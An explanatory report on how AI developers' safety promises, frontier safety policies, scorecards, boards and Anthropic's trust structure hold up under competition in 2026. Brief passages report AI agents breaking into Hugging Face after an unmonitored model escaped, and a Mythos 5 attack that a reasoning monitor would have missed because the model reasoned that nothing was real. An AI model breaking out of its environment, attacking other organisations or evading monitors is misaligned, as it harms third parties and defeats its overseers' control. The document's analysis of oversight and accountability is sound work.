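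Avin and colleagues noted that much of what the public knew about harm from AI came from academics and journalists, who had limited access and often a hostile relationship with the developers. They argued that audits would build trust only if auditors had strong incentives to report accurately and protection when they raised concerns. Two of the paper's authors disclosed that they worked at OpenAI and received funding from it.

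In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla examined AI academics at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies. The study didn't test whether the money changed anyone's conclusions, and some recipients have criticised their funders. But the finding shows how hard it would be to assemble a panel of experts with no financial ties to these companies.

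Access can also come with written restrictions. When Anthropic first offered Mythos for defensive work through Project Glasswing, the participants' agreements prevented them from sharing information about critical software weaknesses they found, even though other organisations might have had the same weaknesses. Anthropic added exceptions in May 2026 after a congressman complained, as described in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

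Keeping a software weakness secret can be sensible, because attackers could use the weakness before anyone repairs it. But the developer had written the rules on what its partners could say, and those rules changed only after a complaint from someone who didn't depend on the developer.

### When a good name depends on good conduct

The wish to be well regarded can also make a company more careful. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that it is possible to build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for everyone. This works only if customers, recruits or governments notice the difference and expect the same from other companies.

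After the accidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training. Fortune (2026) observed that they seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety. Each was also trying not to slow down so much that customers would leave for a rival with a better model. Labs can lose skilled staff as well. The lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports resigned that autumn and publicly criticised the company's culture, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

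One company's openness can put pressure on another. OpenAI published a full technical report on the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August. A week later, Casar (2026) asked Anthropic to commit to a report of comparable depth and to name a date. Anthropic published its long assessment on 9 September. Anthropic had already promised to say more, so Casar's request may not have prompted the assessment. But he could ask for something specific because OpenAI had shown that such a report was possible.

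Criticism works fastest when people can see what they are criticising. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that gave people a less capable model if they were using it to develop frontier AI. Researchers objected, and Anthropic soon said it would make the safeguard visible, according to Fortune (2026). But some had objected because the safeguard would slow AI development, and a company that wants to please its peers will be careful only if those peers value caution.

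If outsiders can see only what a company says, a careless developer can earn the same praise as a careful one by publishing the same words. The Seoul signatories promised "sufficient resources" for safety, but a customer comparing two of them can't see how many testers each employs or how often managers overrule those testers. This makes ethics washing profitable and gives companies a reason to spend money on statements instead of safety work.

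In August, Anthropic told Congress that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented all three break-ins. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs. In September, Anthropic published a more detailed answer, which was more useful and less flattering. The filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks, but the set used when Claude works on its own would have blocked only two. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can compare its account of the worst incident with what the model did.

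## What happens to written safety promises when they become costly?

Outsiders can also compare what a developer does with what it promised. Frontier safety policies are useful for this because a company writes them before it knows what it will have to give up to follow them. But the company can also rewrite them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026.

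The table compares earlier and later wording from three developers. Anthropic restated its 2023 promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and replaced it in *Version 3.0* (2026). OpenAI's later wording comes from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*.

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | February 2026: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the safeguards it recommends to the whole industry |
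| OpenAI | December 2023: to release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower | April 2025: it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: to put work on hold, or add precautions, if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready | February 2025: whether it follows its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules |

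### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic loosened some of its rules long before it gave up the promise. In October 2024 it extended the time allowed between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. It also replaced some exact rules, such as using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, with a general duty to match the effort of a likely attacker. These changes may have produced better tests, but the general duty is harder to audit because it is open to interpretation, while the 1% rule could be checked against the company's records.

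The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

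Anthropic conceded in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for harm that it expected from a pause but had not yet suffered.

The rewrite changed the plan for more dangerous models. For example, security strong enough to resist most operations by the best state hackers became a recommendation for the industry. The rewrite didn't lower any protection already in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation whose initial reaction to the new policy was "rather negative".

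In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to seek outside review of these reports. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". The new promises are much easier to check than the old one, since anybody can see whether a report appeared on time, but they are also much easier to keep.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

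Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists three situations in which competitors' conduct creates a duty for Anthropic.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
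| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to. In the 2013 race model, developers take the fewest precautions when the race is close, so Anthropic's firmest promises apply where the model predicts the least danger.

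Both promises to delay also depend on the definition of "highly capable". In February 2026, Anthropic said a model would qualify if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, the term applied if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automated research.

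The doubling is relative to both the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI and the pace it would otherwise expect. If better chips and methods normally make AI training 9 times as effective in a year, training would have to become about 81 times as effective (9 × 9) in a year to meet the threshold. The July revision added that AI doesn't cross the threshold if it greatly speeds up research but something else slows progress by as much.

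Anthropic says it wants to identify when progress becomes self-reinforcing, and that this has been hard to define. That is a sensible aim, but under this definition Anthropic could hand much of its research to AI before either promise to delay applied.

Some later revisions strengthened the policy. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic has had the power to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, which makes it harder for executives to choose friendly ones.

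### OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework was a smaller retreat than it looked. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk, but could now release a model with "High" capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. However, the old limit also applied to the risk left after safeguards. OpenAI did stop treating persuasion as a danger that could block a release, and said it would deal with political manipulation through its rules on how people use its products.

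The revision also added a competitor clause. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

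Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke this clause. OpenAI tells its internal safety group to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The group could decide that a safeguard matters less because a similar model is already available. Outsiders might learn of this because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may summarise or redact that reasoning where necessary, for example to protect its intellectual property.

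The accidents of 2026 led OpenAI to strengthen its safety promises instead. On 18 August, about a month after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise its framework. Until then, it had not monitored every training run and test in which a model could use tools. In The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the model that escaped was unmonitored because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all such training and testing of its most capable models, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

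OpenAI changed its safety practices before it updated its written safety framework. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected "to further update" the framework before any model reached Critical capability. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that OpenAI's Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, but its link to the framework still led to the April 2025 announcement. This matters less than skipping the safeguards would have, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation and had already tightened its controls on Astra. But the public still lacked updated rules for the kind of model that needed them most. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage, from isolated environments during research to closer monitoring when staff use a model.

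### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind made its safety framework depend on what other developers do a year before Anthropic did, with much less publicity. It has since extended the framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. But it is still unclear who at Google could stop a release without top executives' agreement, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

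Meta's policy had firmer wording when METR quoted it in December 2025. The policy read "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. But the threshold depended on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If Meta compares its model with everything else an attacker could use, including other companies' models, the word "uniquely" can create an unstated exception, because Meta's model would no longer meet the threshold once a rival released a similarly dangerous one.

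xAI promised less. It described the thresholds and procedures in its policy as ones it "may utilize". METR found that the policy set conditions for halting a release but none for halting development. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could find no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. These four are half of the eight companies whose policies had set conditions for halting development.

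Developers now write separate documents to satisfy new laws. OpenAI published one in May 2026 and said the Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go "beyond current legal requirements". In a list that thezvi reproduces, Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's equivalent contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. If a law makes a company follow what it writes in its compliance document, the company has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in a different one.

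### Does a competitor clause make sense?

The argument for a competitor clause is that a careful company's pause does little good if less careful companies carry on. How convincing this is depends on the danger. Suppose Calder delays Wren because criminals could use it to plan cyberattacks. If a rival already sells a similar model with weaker safeguards, the criminals will use that one, and Calder's delay protects few people.

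The argument is much weaker for accidents inside a company. If OpenAI had postponed the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, its agents would not have attacked Hugging Face, however careless its competitors were. A rival's model might have caused some other accident, but it might have done so whether or not OpenAI ran the test. A clause limited to misuse would therefore be easier to defend than one that covers every kind of catastrophe.

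Anthropic also argues that a careful developer needs to stay at the frontier to influence the others. This could be true, and a pause of several years might well end such a company's influence, but a pause of a month is unlikely to. Every leading developer can also believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, they can all use this argument and none of them will pause.

A conditional promise can be worth more than an unconditional one that everybody expects a company to break. Calder and its rival would both do better if both waited than if both launched, but each could do even better by launching alone. If they sign a contract that requires each to wait as long as the other does, and an inspector can check that they comply, neither can launch alone, so both prefer to wait.

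The published clauses lack most of what makes that contract work. No inspector decides whether the conditions hold, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know. Anthropic also asks for strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company could release it from its duty to match the rest. If there were five competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of providing that evidence, there would be only a 33% chance that all five did.

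Under OpenAI's clause, its safeguards stay in force unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic's duty to match its rivals begins only when there is strong evidence that they have been careful. Developers often know little about each other's precautions, so OpenAI's default is safer because missing information leaves its safeguards in place.

OpenAI's clause has a different weakness in that it sets no numerical threshold for "meaningfully". If ten developers each relaxed their safeguards and added half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, each could call its contribution too small to matter, but together they would add about five points. The requirement to remain more careful than the offending rival doesn't prevent this, because a developer can relax its safeguards a lot and still be more careful than a very careless rival.

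In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

### What the scorecards measure

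Outside groups have tried to grade companies on their promises. The best-known effort, the AI Safety Index, gave nine developers these grades in July 2026, on a scale from A+ to F.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
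| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. According to the index's summary, no company scores above C- in this category, but the highest grade given is D+, and six of the nine companies received an F.

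To produce the grades, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the categories they knew about. They used absolute standards, so in principle every company could have passed, but each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how closely the experts agreed on Anthropic's C+.

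The index mostly measures disclosure. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish enough about it. xAI had answered every earlier survey but didn't answer the one for the edition in which it fell from fourth place to seventh, so its lower grade may partly reflect the missing response. The reviewers also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and lacking one would be more serious than not answering a survey.

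The institute's own views may affect the grades. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised against building superintelligence. Some of the graders, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have warned publicly about AI for years. They know the subject well, but a panel with a different outlook might have given higher grades for existential safety. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral would be harder to explain this way, since Anthropic's grade is higher in every category.

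Evidence collection also ended on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations, so the leading companies' relatively good grades don't reflect those accidents.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration began collecting in 2023. They turned each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

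Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A zero doesn't show that a company left its models unprotected, because a company with excellent security would also score zero if it published nothing about it. It might have good reasons to keep the details from attackers. But such a company had still asked the public to trust a promise without providing a way to check it, which was the main criticism in the study.

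OpenAI ranked first in this study and second in the index, behind Anthropic. Both rankings could be right, because a company can be good at documenting eight old promises but less good at making new ones.

### Broken, rewritten or too vague to test

A company breaks a promise if the promise applied, its terms were clear, and the company didn't do what it said. For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, agreeing to publish a safety framework by the next international AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai still hadn't published one. Other signatories were also late, as twenty companies had signed by December 2025 but METR counted twelve published policies that month.

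Writing a framework takes few resources, so competition probably didn't force Z.ai to break its promise. A more likely reason is that nobody penalised companies that missed the deadline. Z.ai had promised to publish a policy of its own, so following China's binding rules would not fulfil that promise, though Z.ai could offer it as a defence.

OpenAI may have broken a more expensive promise. In July 2023 the company said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. The four years weren't over, so this is less clear-cut than a missed deadline, but it is better evidence of what happens when safety work competes for scarce resources.

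A company that changes a promise before it applies never violates the text. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised its rules for preventing the theft of models that could help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. The revised rules no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under those rules.

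Anthropic's stated reasons for the change were that large numbers of people were more likely to misuse a model by getting past its safeguards than by obtaining a stolen copy, and that few employees were capable of stealing one. The argument is reasonable, and a company naturally examines a rule most closely just before it has to follow it. But that is also when it learns how burdensome the rule will be, so outsiders who see only the new text can't tell whether the closer examination or the burden led to the change.

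People still disagree about whether Anthropic's 2026 rewrite belongs in the same category. The employee who led it wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The employee said it was understandable that people had thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter objected that Anthropic's staff had never described the promise as conditional on other companies. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

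Anthropic's reading of the text is the better one, since amending a policy that allows amendments doesn't break it. But a promise is valuable because other people can rely on it. By February 2026, the employee had been pushing for the change for about a year. During that year, Anthropic published a version that still described the policy as a public commitment not to train dangerous models without safeguards. Someone who relied on that sentence when taking a job there, or when arguing that a law was unnecessary, had reason to feel misled.

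OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is too vague to test. It sets no number and names no kind of evidence that would show the company had failed, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision about whether the safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published on AI Lab Watch, calls the 2025 framework "clearly better" than the old one but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it specifies so little about how sure OpenAI has to be. Calder's policy was also too vague. It required "robust" safeguards, which let the chief executive settle on ten days without openly breaking it.

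A safety promise can be specific enough to test and still be weak. xAI's August 2025 policy allowed a model to be released if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models say things they don't believe when pressured.

OpenAI's new monitoring rules are specific and demanding. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An auditor could use the alert records to check whether staff complied in time.

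## Can boards, trusts and public-benefit charters hold against investors and founders?

A chief executive can waive a safety rule unless someone else in the company has the power to stop them. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave such power to people who were supposed to be free of commercial pressure. OpenAI's directors used theirs in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to take him back four days later.

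### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business. The non-profit's directors chose their own successors, could dismiss the chief executive, and had no legal duty to increase shareholders' profits, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned in protest. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

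The directors had overlooked how much depended on the staff. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. On 20 November Microsoft said it would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who joined them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned.

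The share sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back, even if they had no opinion about his honesty. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable, because they could go without losing their salaries. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology. The directors could have kept legal control of OpenAI, but they might have had almost no staff left. On 21 November they agreed to Altman's return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

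Nobody can say how many employees would have signed without the money. Some admired Altman, some probably signed because their colleagues had, and the board had given them almost no explanation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, caused the dismissal. The crisis is therefore an imperfect guide to what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous model. Directors who could show staff alarming test results might keep more support, though staff would still have shares to sell.

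### What Musk's lawsuit revealed

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a rival, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, claiming that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose he had given tens of millions of dollars to support. He stood to gain commercially from winning, but the case also produced sworn testimony about the 2023 crisis.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of his material came from another executive, Mira Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the people involved. He said the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. He also testified that, after the dismissal, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, which could have put Anthropic's leaders in charge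 of OpenAI.

The directors therefore had much more to say about Altman than they told the staff. They may have had legal reasons for saying so little, and some of the memo's claims may have been wrong. But they were asking several hundred people to risk a lot of money based on one vague sentence.

The case also revealed private notes from 2017 in which Brockman worried that it would be a lie to promise that OpenAI would stay a non-profit and then convert it a few months later. OpenAI replied that Musk was quoting selectively and had himself wanted a for-profit company under his control. The trial ended in May 2026, when the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to him, but it suggests that even a founding donor may struggle to enforce a charity's purpose.

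### OpenAI since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have sued to stop it. OpenAI dropped that part of its plan in May 2025. In October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the corporation.

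California and Delaware attached conditions. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, Stokel-Walker reports. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware also required the directors of the business to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security.

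An internal group advises on whether a model is safe enough to release, but Altman, or someone he designates, still normally makes the decision. The committee can overrule it, but needs to know enough about the model to judge whether it should. It isn't publicly known to have halted a release. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, press reports described the decision as the company's own.

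Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement gives stronger protection than the earlier proposals, but that with directors serving on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this concern. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings but has no vote there.

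Even a conscientious director with no shares might hesitate to halt a release, because the foundation's charitable funds depend on the value of the business. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought in 2026, the foundation's stake would be worth $325 billion. If halting a release reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would have $3.25 billion less for its charitable work.

The conditions may not last, either. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The attorneys general could refuse, but they are elected politicians, and their successors may care less about the subject.

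### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, chose a different design. The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to choose directors and doesn't own or run the company. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The Trust at first chose one of five directors and now chooses four of seven.

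Anthropic's November 2026 listing added a second centre of power. The table shows who can vote on what, according to the company's prospectus and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Holder | Class of share | What the holder can vote on | Does the class carry a financial stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (a single share) | Election and removal of four directors | No |
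| The seven co-founders | F (a single share) | General matters and the other three directors, with 50.1% of the vote | No, but the founders also own Class A shares |
| Public investors | A | The same matters as Class F, with the remaining 49.9% shared among all Class A holders | Yes |
| Employees other than founders | E | A few special matters | No |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | N | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

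According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can decide an ordinary shareholder vote. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth in Anthropic, and this arrangement lets them do so without losing control.

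Founder control ends some time after fewer than three of the seven founders remain. Lichtenberg says 90 days, while the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* says about three years. After that, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election at a time, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* These staggered terms make a hostile takeover slower, but the trust can still choose a majority of the directors.

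### What the trust can do with its majority

The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company spokesperson said so in 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* draws the same conclusion from the prospectus. But a board can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trust could appoint four directors willing to dismiss him.

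Suppose Calder had this structure in the week before Wren's launch. On Friday the chief executive cuts the retest to ten days. The trust has no vote on releases, so it first has to find out about the cut. It can then ask the directors it chose to intervene, but they don't have to obey, because they owe their duties to the company, not the trust. If they refuse, the trust can replace them, and the new majority can order the full month of testing. All of this has to happen before Wren goes on sale, so the trust is much better placed to change a company's general direction than to stop a particular release.

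*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes rules under which Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a sale of most of the company's shares. Its examples don't include an ordinary release. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, said in late October that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. The trust does have one direct power over safety work, which is to approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports.

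The trust's majority also depends on its seats being filled. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of whom were Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Under the rules at that time, the chief executive could break a tie, so Amodei would have decided any safety question that split the board evenly that summer. thezvi notes that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others under the new structure, and the trust needs all four for a majority.

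The trust had four members and an empty seat at the time of the filing. The members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. thezvi calls it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Christiano, the safety researcher now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the trust's early members. Trustees don't need to be able to test a model, but those who can't will depend more on what the company's staff say about it.

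Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview with Stokel-Walker. He also said he hadn't seen any explicit rule that Anthropic's executives must defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both seem to be the trust's choices. But because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors, according to The Standard. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, so a trust meant to make the board more independent has also given an executive more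 influence over it.

### How founders and shareholders can dissolve the trust

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, warned that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under rules Anthropic hadn't published. In June 2026, Fortune reported that a large enough majority of investors could still end it.

Dissolving the trust now takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Investors can no longer dissolve it by themselves, and any one founder can block this by refusing. The change protects the trust better against investors, but it helps less if the trust wants to restrain the founders and they all agree that the trust is wrong.

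Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that if the trust wanted to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". thezvi also concludes from the prospectus that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' special votes come almost entirely from shares they have pledged to charity, so those who pledged the most have the most say.

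Money could still influence how employees vote. Anthropic's 5,300 employees have combined holdings of an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR, an average of about $44 million each. If a delay reduced the share price by 5%, the average employee would lose about $2.2 million on paper. Many hold far less than the average, and some joined because they worry about AI, so they might well side with the trust. But Anthropic's staff could help defeat the trust by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did to defeat their board in 2023.

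TIME reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Brian Israel, assured investors and customers in 2023 that what happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could. Israel was right that the trust can't dismiss a chief executive overnight. But no share structure prevents employees from leaving for a rival, and OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to do so.

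Anthropic defends the structure by saying that the trust's arrangements insulate the trustees from financial interest and give them enough independence to weigh the public's interests alongside shareholders'. In the prospectus, it also calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure".

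There is a good argument for being able to dissolve the trust. Its members choose their own successors, so nobody outside could vote them out if they became incompetent or fell under someone's influence. Anthropic has also said it wants to keep some flexibility in case circumstances change. But it could have given the final say to a court or regulator instead of to the people the trust may need to overrule.

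### What public-benefit status requires

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors can have a legal duty to put shareholders' financial interests first, particularly when they sell the company. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained that Twitter's directors couldn't properly have refused such a high offer just because they thought Musk was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was the right owner.

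Directors of a public-benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns, the stated public benefit, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. A court will generally accept their decision if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and chose something that some person of sound judgment could approve. Directors who had read the safety reports could therefore usually defend either an early release or a costly delay.

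People harmed by the company can't sue its directors for striking the wrong balance. If criminals used Wren to attack a hospital, the hospital could try to sue Calder for the damage under ordinary liability law, but it couldn't sue Calder's directors for neglecting the public benefit. Only shareholders can do that, and they need to own at least 2% of the company. If the company's shares trade on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

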